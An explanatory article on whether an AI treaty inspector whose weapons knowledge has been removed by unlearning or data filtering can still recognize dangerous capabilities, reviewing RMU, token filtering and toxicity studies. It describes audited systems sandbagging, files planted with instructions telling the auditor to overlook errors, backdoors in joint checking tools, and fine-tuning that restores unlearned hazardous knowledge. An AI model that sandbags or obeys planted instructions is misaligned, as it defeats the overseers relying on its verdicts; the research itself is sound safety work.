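# Can an AI inspector recognize dangerous capabilities after its own dangerous knowledge has been removed?

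## What is a restricted AI inspector, and why would anyone remove its knowledge?

A restricted AI inspector is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence (AI) model that would check whether another AI system follows agreed rules, after its makers have removed or withheld its knowledge of certain dangers, such as how to build a weapon. The idea comes from work on international agreements about AI. States that distrust each other may accept limits on their AI systems only if they can check that the others respect them. Checking normally means letting an outsider see valuable secrets, including the trained model, the data and code behind it, and the records of its use. An AI inspector could examine these instead of a person and report only a verdict. The model being inspected, together with its records and outputs, is called the audited system.

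Nobody appears to have deployed a restricted inspector, and no published study seems to have removed a model's dangerous knowledge and then tested it as an inspector. Evidence on whether one could work therefore has to come from related experiments and the history of weapons inspection.

### An inspector that returns only a verdict

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the plainest description of a jointly built inspector, the "Evaluations Bot", which is one of dozens of possible ways it lists to check a treaty. Two countries would design the bot together, so that each could check that the other had hidden nothing in it, and would run it in a data center they both trust to test what each country's models can do. Scher and Thiergart think a good test may need more than a fixed exam, including repeated experiments and further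 training of the audited model, with direct access to its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Most governments would not give a foreign inspector that much access, but they might give it to a bot that outputs only a final result. Scher and Thiergart call the broader class "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", borrowing loosely from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In late 2024 they guessed that it would take one to four years to develop.

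In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare AI auditors with hard-coded software and human auditors. Hard-coded software runs only tests written in advance, which requires a lot of foresight. Human auditors can invent new tests in response to what they find, but they remember the secrets they see, and the paper even mentions physically isolating volunteers. An AI auditor could adapt as humans do, and its operators could wipe its memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues find it unclear, however, when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough for the job.

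*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google, 2025) gives the fullest account of how to restrict the model. It describes a "trusted capable model environment", in which parties who distrust each other agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model must keep no memory of what it sees, information must flow in and out only along channels that everyone can verify, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private user data unsafely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. Both approve the prompt, the model reads the code and the database, and it can output only YES or NO.

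In this scheme, sealing the model in a box protects privacy but does not make its answers correct. That depends on the model's competence. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small model that Google has since replaced, to check three-colourings of a thousand random graphs, it was right 35% of the time. Newer models would surely do better, but correctness would still depend on the model's abilities, and removing an inspector's knowledge interferes with those.

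At least one prototype of a verdict-only auditor now exists, though its knowledge has not been removed. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system built at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in which a model reads a private codebase and answers an outside party's questions with one of four words: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits, which is too few to reveal a full 256-bit cryptographic key and far too few to reveal a model's weights.

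Rowstron tried this on the code of 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Two of the questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. All but five of the answers were the expected yes, and the five exceptions looked correct to a human reader. When Rowstron paired the code with a randomly chosen wrong paper, every answer to those two questions changed to no. This is decent evidence that a model can do useful checking through a very narrow channel. But Rowstron only emulated the secure hardware and used an off-the-shelf Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the reasoning, and none of the questions concerned dangerous abilities.

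### Why take knowledge out

The narrow channel protects the audited party's secrets but not the inspector's own knowledge, because that knowledge is stored in the inspector's weights, and rivals will want to examine those weights before trusting them.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that one side could plant a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in a jointly developed checking tool and later use it to feign compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that, with today's secure processors, fully proving what is running in the box is practical only for models whose weights are public. Openness would therefore make the inspector easier to trust, but it would also give everyone access to the inspector's knowledge. Anyone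 with a copy of the weights, including a thief, can run the model outside the box with no filter on its answers and train it further to bring out whatever it knows.

Even without further training, an attacker can get a model to ignore its rules with an input called a jailbreak. Scher and Thiergart note that AI systems will need better resistance to jailbreaks before they can do this kind of work. A copy of the weights makes the problem worse, since an attacker can use it to search for a working jailbreak offline. Removing knowledge helps in part, because a jailbreak cannot extract a weapon recipe that the inspector never learned. But it does not stop a jailbreak from causing a false verdict. Rowstron concedes that an audited party could plant instructions in its own files telling the auditor to overlook errors, and relies on a signed record of every file read to expose the cheating afterwards.

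Removing the knowledge also protects the side that supplied it. Testing a model for chemical, biological or nuclear abilities draws on information that governments guard, and Bucknall and colleagues count its leakage to the other side among the main risks of cooperating on such tests. They also expect a leading state to hesitate where joint work might help a rival catch up. An inspector that could recognize every route to a weapon would contain its expert advisers' knowledge in compact form, and it would sit in the other side's data center.

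The value of removing an inspector's dangerous knowledge depends on which parties will use it. The case for removal is fairly weak between two states with mature weapons programs, because they would learn little from a model that has read the same open literature as their scientists. It is stronger where one party knows much more than the other, or where dozens of states would receive copies. Secure hardware could also help contain the knowledge, and Baker and colleagues point to a small UK pilot of confidential evaluations as an early use of it. But they expect current versions of that hardware to be hackable, which makes removal attractive as a second line of defence.

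Developers have two broad ways to limit a model's dangerous knowledge. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge, while data filtering keeps the material out of the training data. Scher and Thiergart list both as limits that countries might accept on their own models. With a restricted inspector, developers instead apply them to the model that does the inspecting.

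### The dilemma

One objection to removing an inspector's knowledge of a danger is that it may then not notice that danger. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez, Fu and colleagues raise a version of this objection, writing that "removing dual-use knowledge can create blind spots in the model's safety mechanisms". Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves both harmless and harmful ends. Their example is a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities and so fails to identify and avoid similar ones in new settings. They conclude that robust safeguards may require "preserving some of the very knowledge we aim to remove".

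That argument comes with an example but no experiment, and it concerns a model guarding its own behaviour. It seems to extend naturally to a model inspecting others, since identifying a vulnerability is much the same task whoever wrote the code. But an inspector has help that a lone model lacks, such as a reference sheet prepared by experts, and it may need to know much less to recognize a dangerous capability than to use one. So the argument gives good reason to suspect a blind spot but doesn't show how large it is.

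How many dangers an inspector misses matters less than whether the misses share a cause. Scher and Thiergart, discussing automatic filters on a model's inputs and outputs, observe that a filter could miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious violation takes many queries and catching one is enough. If a filter catches each query with a probability of 10%, independently of the rest, the chance that it misses all of fifty is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. This reasoning fails when the misses are not independent. An inspector that lacks the concept it needs has a blind spot, meaning a class of dangers that it misses however many examples it sees. An audited party that knows what its rival removed from the inspector also knows which dangerous capabilities it could hide.

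Preparing to remove dangerous knowledge also creates a risk. Scher and Thiergart point out that filtering requires somebody to define the dangerous knowledge first, which "runs some risk of proliferating that knowledge". They were writing about countries' own models, but the problem is worse for a joint inspector because both sides have to agree on the definition. Unlearning has the same problem, since the usual methods require someone to compile examples of what the model should forget. A government that gives its rival a precise list of what the inspector must not know also reveals which facts it considers decisive.

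The parties could keep the list vague by removing whole subjects, such as all of virology, instead of a few techniques within them. This would reveal almost nothing, but it would also remove a great deal of harmless science, along with much of what an inspector would use to tell a vaccine project from something more dangerous.

### What an inspection asks of the inspector

Whether the dilemma matters depends on which of at least three jobs the inspector is doing. It may read records such as training data, code and usage logs. It may grade the audited system's answers to test questions. Or it may try elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to draw out abilities that the audited system does not show on its own.

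Knowledge also comes in levels, and a medical stand-in shows them without touching on any weapon. Suppose two parties treat the management of blood thinners as a restricted subject, and their rule forbids any AI system that can handle it at a specialist's level. The inspector asks the audited system what to do about the medicine when a patient on warfarin needs a tooth out. Imagine three possible replies:

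- The patient should ask the dentist and the doctor who prescribed the drug.
- This is an emergency with a risk of fatal bleeding: stop the warfarin at once and inject protamine to reverse it.
- Test the patient's clotting shortly beforehand, continue the warfarin if the result is in the usual range, and control any bleeding at the site.

The reply about the dentist is harmless. The emergency reply sounds alarming but is wrong, because protamine reverses heparin, a different blood thinner, and not warfarin. Only the dull reply about clotting tests is correct, and under the parties' rule it is the one that should count against the system.

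An inspector with only topic recognition can tell that all three texts concern blood thinners, but it cannot rank them. If it goes by tone, it will flag the protamine reply and pass the clotting test, so it will flag a system that does not know the subject and pass one that does. It also needs discrimination within the topic, which is the ability to tell the dangerous from the harmless and the correct from the wrong inside a restricted subject. Know-how is a further level, the ability to write the correct reply unaided. The hope for a restricted inspector is that these levels can be separated, so that developers could remove the know-how and either keep enough discrimination or supply it from outside. For example, a pharmacy clerk who could never have drawn up the plan might still check it against a reference sheet.

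Reading records seems to require the least knowledge. An inspector can add up computing time without knowing any biology. Baker and colleagues mention a developer who honestly declares training data that contains forbidden biological sequences and hopes that nobody notices. To catch this, the inspector needs at least topic recognition, and perhaps more if the rule forbids some sequences and allows others. Scher and Thiergart make the same point about filters, since a ban on all cybersecurity content is easier to enforce than a ban on offensive uses alone. Grading requires discrimination, or an answer key that supplies it.

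Drawing out hidden abilities looks hardest. Suppose the audited system always sends the patient back to the dentist, although it could have given the specialist's reply. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. The inspector has to suspect that the system can do more, decide what to try next, and notice when a half-right reply means it is getting closer, which may take something close to know-how. Scher and Thiergart think that proving sufficient elicitation may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems, even without assuming that the inspector is restricted. Yet they intended the Evaluations Bot to do this work by probing a rival's model interactively and adapting as it went.

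## What do unlearning and data filtering take out of a model?

A model that fails a test on a restricted subject may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but be unable to use it. The test can't distinguish these cases, but the difference could matter a great deal for an inspector, which has to notice dangerous material without being able to produce it. Current unlearning methods mostly block the use of knowledge that stays in the model. Data filtering comes closer to keeping the model from having the knowledge at all, though some still gets through.

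### Scrambling the forbidden text

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented a test of weapons-related knowledge and an unlearning method that lowers a model's score on it. The published version of the test, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The unlearning method, now called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), is old by the standards of the field, but newer work such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

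RMU works on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes from a text and passes to the next layer. Its users first collect two piles of text, a "forget" set on the restricted subject and a "retain" set of ordinary writing. They then train the finished model a little further, so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖a′(f) − c·u‖² + α·‖a′(r) − a(r)‖²

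Here f is a passage from the forget set and r is a passage from the retain set. At one chosen layer, a is the original model's activations and a′ is the activations of the model being changed. The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, c scales it up, and α is the weight on the second part of the loss.

The first part is smallest when every forbidden passage produces the same large, meaningless vector c·u, and the second when ordinary passages produce exactly what they did before training. After training, the later layers receive noise on forbidden text and their usual input on everything else.

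RMU works only if the model can distinguish the two kinds of text by their words alone, since no label marks them when the model is in use. Suppose the restricted subject is blood thinners, and the model reads "stop the warfarin tonight" and then "stop the meeting tonight". If the early layers produced similar activations for both phrases, one of the two parts of the loss would stay large. Training can lower both parts only by making the model respond to whatever separates the two kinds of text. An RMU model therefore contains an unintended detector of forbidden text.

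The detector is probably crude. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but found that the method worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the texts to be forgotten, because otherwise the model started to relearn what it was supposed to forget. So the model only had to recognize topics well enough to separate specialist papers from encyclopedia articles, and nothing in the training rewarded it for telling texts on the same topic apart.

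### How much of the effect is noise

Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise injected when the model processes harmful text, rather than from removing the knowledge. The source is apparently *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024. The note compares a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two versions had similar activations until the layer that RMU targets, where the changed model's activations suddenly became much larger. The changed model then wrote gibberish.

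When the researchers cancelled the noise, the model wrote coherent sentences again and regained about 71% of the score it had lost on the WMDP biology questions and about 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. It did not regain the rest, so RMU does more than hide the knowledge. The researchers suggest that RMU takes over neurons that used to serve the restricted subjects, but an early check of this idea was inconclusive. They spent a few days on the work and tested one model, so the percentages could differ in other models. Even so, one of RMU's developers, replying to the note, wondered whether the method should still count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal.

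An inspector treated with RMU would produce gibberish when given the texts it is meant to inspect. Its operators could perhaps treat the gibberish as an alarm, but vaccine research would presumably set it off too. An audited party could also scatter harmless virology through its files to keep the inspector from reading them.

### Keeping the text out of training

Data filtering happens before the model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it on several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

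O'Brien and colleagues began with the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set and used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to list their key terms. A simple text search cleared every document that contained fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total. In the full pipeline, the remaining documents go to a classifier, a small language model they trained on about 198,000 labelled texts to separate papers close to bioweapons work from general biology and from everything else. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

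They compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialist text. The weak filter used the classifier in the final stage and dropped only 4.96% of that stage's documents. So the classifier cleared almost half of what the word list had caught in that stage, which gives an idea of how much harmless science a crude filter removes.

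The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, only slightly above the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues found for always picking the longest answer. They therefore used two harder versions of the test. One leaves out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

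The filtered models fell to chance with the options hidden. With the options visible, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that also scrambles activations on forbidden text. These results are closed-book, so they don't rule out a filtered model using dangerous facts it is given. The models tested also had fairly little dangerous knowledge to lose, and a frontier model, the kind worth using as an inspector, would start with far more.

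### Filtering single words

A web page about growing lettuce indoors may contain one clause on food poisoning. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the page or keep the clause. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

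The experiments tested two ways to filter medical tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With token removal, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens when it predicts the words around them. Token removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

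Rathi and Radford measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then work out how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to do as well. They report the ratio as a slowdown. For the largest models, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, which means the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times.

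The larger number, a factor of 7,000, is probably less exact than it looks. Rathi and Radford say their models span two orders of magnitude in computing power, so the figure seems to come from extending the trend line below the smallest model they trained. Still, other tests also suggest that filtering weakened the models' medical knowledge. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the largest models answered common health questions in their own words, an AI judge rated the token-filtered ones about ten times less correct than the unfiltered one. Document filtering did less damage. The effect of both kinds of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering larger models.

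Token filtering depends on classifying tokens accurately. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding even a small number of random errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, but the models then got worse at everything else.

### How long the removal lasts

The cleanest test of whether a model has lost knowledge is to train it further on unrelated text. Such text cannot teach virology, so any virology that comes back must have been in the model all along. RMU does badly on this test. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that training on ten unrelated examples can recover most of the hazardous abilities. The effect of circuit breaking also wore off quickly when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia text, while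 the models trained on filtered data showed no more hazardous knowledge than before.

Results from further training on the restricted subject itself are harder to interpret. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model, so a good score afterwards may only reflect what the model learned from the test. Such tests can still show how two methods compare if both models get the same training.

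Rathi and Radford made this comparison by training their models on medical papers until each did as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as the model treated with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering only 1.5 times as many. These gaps widened as models grew, because RMU lost its durability faster than filtering did. Before the training on medical papers, RMU had looked the most thorough because its model was by far the worst at predicting medical text, which is a good reason not to judge removal by a score taken right afterwards.

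*Deep Ignorance* gives a more favourable picture of document filtering. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of WMDP's biology papers, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Still, 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the text, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. That may stop a thief or a small group, but it would hardly stop a state with its own weapons scientists.

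The literature of 2026 has not found an unlearning method that closes the gap. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, survey work up to the middle of that year and distinguish three depths of removal:

- Behavioural suppression stops the model from expressing the knowledge under ordinary prompting.
- Representation-level attenuation weakens the knowledge inside the model.
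- True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one trained without the text.

The survey concludes that no method it reviews reliably achieves true forgetting, which it sets as the minimum for hazardous knowledge. It focuses on methods that adjust the model's weights using gradients, as ordinary training does, and covers other approaches more briefly.

By that definition, unlearning tries to match a model trained on filtered data, but with less compute. Filtering does not guarantee ignorance, though. Barez and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities can emerge when a model combines pieces of harmless knowledge, and a filter for dangerous text would not catch those pieces. Rathi and Radford add that a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few dangerous samples the filter misses.

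### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

An inspector needs the harmless knowledge around a danger, so the side effects of removing knowledge matter as much as the removal itself. The simplest kind of unlearning, gradient ascent, trains a model to do worse on the forbidden text and tends to disrupt unrelated abilities. RMU and related methods disrupt them less. The scores below are for CUT, an earlier variant in which Li and colleagues pushed the model's activations in the direction that separates "You are a novice" from "You are an expert". MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects.

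| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

A rival method called LLMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score to 45.2% and still left it with 59.5% on the WMDP biology questions. CUT did much better on MMLU, losing only 1.5 points. But on individual subjects, Li and colleagues found that CUT preserved scores in college biology and college computer science while it "greatly drops performance" in virology and computer security. They conclude that it removes too much, including introductory material.

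Such damage barely changes an overall score. If the exam weighted its 57 subjects equally and a model lost 30 points in each of two subjects, its average would fall by 60/57, or about one point. Anyone choosing an inspector by its overall score would miss a large loss in the subjects most closely related to the dangerous knowledge.

The crude detector explains the gap in the model's knowledge fairly well, since a model trained to separate virology papers from Wikipedia articles isn't trained to treat a virology textbook differently from the papers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that methods like RMU disturb activations without selecting which features to change, even though harmful and harmless knowledge overlap in those activations. Newer methods slightly improve the tradeoff between removing harmful knowledge and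 keeping the rest. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores on models of 8 and 34 billion parameters. These scores are still multiple-choice averages, with the weakness just described.

Filtering seems to do less damage than unlearning, but the evidence has a gap around virology. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, and they checked high-school and college biology separately. They left virology and medical genomics out of that check because both overlap heavily with what they were trying to remove. Rathi and Radford likewise counted virology as part of medicine, the subject they were trying to remove. They report a slight loss in biology and none in the other sciences or the humanities. Both choices make sense for testing a filter, which is supposed to remove its target, but they mean that neither study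 shows how much harmless virology a model could keep.

### Who writes the list

A list of what to remove can itself spread dangerous knowledge, so WMDP leaves out the worst of it. Its questions cover precursors and components of weapons knowledge, and topics close to it, on the theory that a model that lacks these will lack the weapons knowledge too. Specialists flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and Li and colleagues kept 122 such biology questions private. The two models they tested scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. So removing the related knowledge seems to remove the most sensitive knowledge too, which gives some support to the idea that rival states could keep their list vague.

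Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues took WMDP as their boundary and acknowledge that they do not address where the boundary should run. In practice, AI models drew much of it. Llama 3.3 chose the key terms in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rathi and Radford defined medicine using features found inside one model and sorted into medical and non-medical by another. This is convenient for research, but it would give the parties building a joint inspector a new reason for distrust, because the party that supplied the labelling model could influence which side of the boundary its own specialities fell on. Barez and colleagues also expect developers to revise the target repeatedly as they discover new ways for a harmful ability to show itself, and under a treaty each revision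 could require another negotiation.

In some methods, such as the one in *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), developers list the skills a model should keep, and the method removes the rest. Developers of an inspector would then not have to foresee every danger, and a rival would learn nothing about weapons from a list that includes reading code and adding up computing time. But the inspector would lack any knowledge its developers did not expect it to need. That might be acceptable for checking records against a fixed rule. It seems a poor fit for drawing out hidden abilities, where the inspector has to follow up on surprises.

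### What removal may do to recognition

These experiments suggest the hypothesis that safer methods of removing dangerous knowledge produce worse inspectors, though none of them tested it on an inspector. Suppression may preserve recognition because it leaves the knowledge in place, and RMU depends on a working detector. But a suppressed inspector would not be safe to share, since anyone with its weights could restore the knowledge with a little further training. Filtering removes knowledge more thoroughly and lastingly, so it may remove recognition along with know-how.

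The trade-off may be less strict than that. RMU's detector identifies a topic and then scrambles the activations needed for finer judgements, so an RMU inspector could still recognize the topic but lose the ability to make distinctions within it. A filtered model might still detect that a text is unlike its training data. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could still identify medical text, though telling one kind of medicine from another was harder for them.

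## Does a model still recognize a subject it was never taught?

Published experiments seem to conflict. Models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognizing toxicity, which suggests that a model must see something in training to recognize it later. Yet models trained without medical text can still separate it from other text almost as well as models trained with it. The most likely explanation is that the medical task is easier, because the model only has to detect that a text is unlike its training data. If so, a restricted inspector could still recognize a topic but lose the ability to make most distinctions within it, and the most direct test of such distinctions had poor results.

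### Filtering out toxic text

The older evidence concerns toxicity, meaning profanity, insults, threats and attacks on groups of people. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered copies of C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored each page with Perspective, an automated service that rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and dropped every page that scored above a cut-off. The mildest of their five cut-offs kept 98% of the data and the strictest kept 61%. They also tried an inverse filter, which dropped the least toxic pages and kept 92%.

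They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless writing and tested it on new ones. The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. The inverse filter produced the best identification on every dataset. Every model received the same labelled examples, but these did not make up for what the filter had removed. This is discouraging for a restricted inspector, since labelled examples are the obvious remedy for a gap in its training.

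The strict filter also left less text to learn from, but that probably doesn't explain the whole loss. When Longpre and colleagues filtered out low-quality pages instead, toxicity identification improved by about 2%, and kept improving even after the filter had removed more than half the data.

In another experiment, they trained models on the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, and left out one kind of source at a time. Leaving out OpenWeb, a set of web pages with a lot of toxic text, lowered the score on one test from 90.8 to 90.3, and on a test designed to be difficult for classifiers from 88.7 to 86.4. Leaving out academic papers removed nearly twice as much text and changed no score by more than half a point. So the models lost some ability to recognize toxicity but kept most of it, and they lost more on the harder examples. An inspector will often face harder examples, because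 an audited party with something to hide won't supply easy ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with almost no rules. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. The models' ability to detect toxic statements rose steadily with that share.

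To look inside the models, they used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. It flags a text when

w·a + b > 0

where a is the list of activations, and the weights w and the offset b are what training the probe sets. Such a simple classifier can do little by itself, so its accuracy shows how clearly the model's own activations separate two kinds of text.

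Li, Chen and colleagues used 8,960 statements that people had labelled as toxic or not to fit a probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between words. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none. The difference was statistically clear (p = 0.0002) but small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). The model trained on 4chan data also had more heads that separated toxic from non-toxic text especially well.

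Their explanation is that rare concepts get crowded. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to put them in, so some concepts must share directions. The paper measures the "entanglement" of concept i as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ·vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction of its own, and a value of 1 means that it shares its direction completely with another concept. In a toy network with 12 features in 4 dimensions, even the best arrangement has an average entanglement of √(8/44), or about 0.43. A feature that was rare in the training data overlapped with its neighbours more than the others did, and the overlap fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. By analogy, a probe looking for a concept that was filtered out may pick up unrelated concepts that lie in nearly the same direction.

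A third study often cited alongside these two, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), measures how well models resist attacks rather than whether they recognize a subject. The researchers scored web text for risk from 0 to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then trained all the models to refuse harmful requests, and at first almost no attacks succeeded. After further training on school mathematics problems, 38.8% of attacks succeeded against the model trained on unselected text, and 43.8% against the model trained only on text scored 0. When the researchers added risky text rewritten to explain its dangers, the rate fell to 33.6%.

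Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. They may be right, but a model can recognize a harmful request and still comply, so compliance is weak evidence about recognition. They also warn that training only on the safest text risks losing factual coverage, which could have affected the result. The evidence for a loss of recognition therefore comes mainly from the other two studies, which both find a loss and suggest that it is modest.

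### Leaving out medicine

Rathi and Radford ran similar tests on the models they had trained without medical text, and most of the results were much more encouraging. They trained a linear probe on each model to classify single tokens as medical or non-medical, using about two million labelled tokens. The probes on filtered models were only slightly worse than those on unfiltered ones. Small models trained with token filtering lagged somewhat, but the gap closed as model size increased.

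A probe is a separate classifier attached to the model, but Rathi and Radford also tested whether the model itself could act on the distinction. They fine-tuned their chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

The model trained with token removal, which was never shown the words marked as medical, refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. It did not refuse everyday requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking, which was shown those words but not trained to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions, so it would be nearly useless as an inspector.

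That last result may be less serious than it looks. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few everyday requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one on health questions. A one-token signal is closer to what a verdict-only inspector would produce. But since the form of the answer matters this much, anyone building an inspector would have to test it with the exact output format it will use.

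Document filtering may have done worse because it left so much medical vocabulary in the training data. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, while their document filter removed only 18%. At least 59% of all documents therefore contained some medical vocabulary and still went into training, so medical words were not especially unfamiliar to the resulting model. Token removal left a much clearer difference between what the model had and had not been trained on, which seems to have made the refusal task easier.

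### Why both results can be right

Rathi and Radford explain the conflict with the toxicity studies similarly. They argue that a model that has learned nothing about medicine can refuse medical questions just by distinguishing tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. This shortcut doesn't work for toxicity. A sentence such as "people like you should go back where you came from" contains only common words, all of which a model trained on polite text has seen. To recognize the sentence as toxic, the model has to identify how the words are being used, which it had few chances to learn.

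O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that models represent knowledge and toxicity differently. They first tried to remove toxicity with the kind of loss they use for dangerous knowledge, which reduced toxic output by only 2–3%. A method designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. The toxicity probes they fitted at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B mostly pointed in quite different directions, so no single direction represented toxicity throughout the model.

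None of this proves the explanation about familiar and unfamiliar tokens, but it is a reason not to apply the toxicity results directly to weapons knowledge. If the explanation is right, how well a restricted inspector recognizes dangerous material depends on the subject. Virology has a large vocabulary of its own, so a model that had never been taught it would probably still register a virology paper as unfamiliar. Computer security is closer to toxicity, because code that attacks a system uses the same languages, commands and libraries as code that maintains it. An inspector without security training might therefore fail to flag an attack as unusual.

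The evidence is thinner for unlearning. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a model unlearns hazardous knowledge and then serves as a classifier of hazardous text. RMU, the method that scrambles activations on forbidden text, needs a working detector inside the model. The toxicity method of Atil and colleagues pushes the other way. At each of nine layers they first fit a probe that detects toxicity, with weights wᵢ, and then train the model on toxic text to reduce

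loss = Σᵢ (a′ᵢ·wᵢ)²

where a′ᵢ is the changed model's activations at layer i. They add a second term that protects ordinary text. The loss is zero when the activations have no component along wᵢ, in which case the original probe no longer responds to toxic text. A newly trained probe might still find toxicity along another direction, but their experiments measure how much toxic text the models write, so they don't settle this. The choice of unlearning method could therefore decide whether an inspector keeps a detector or loses it.

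### Distinctions within the subject

If a filtered model recognizes medicine only because it is unfamiliar, it should have trouble telling one medical field from another. Rathi and Radford tested this by fitting probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. All the models separated each field from non-medical text about equally well, but the token-filtered models were substantially worse than the unfiltered model at separating the two fields from each other. They conclude that filtering does not allow fine control over several removed subjects at once. That hardly matters for their purpose, which is to make a model refuse any question it can't answer, but an inspector needs finer control.

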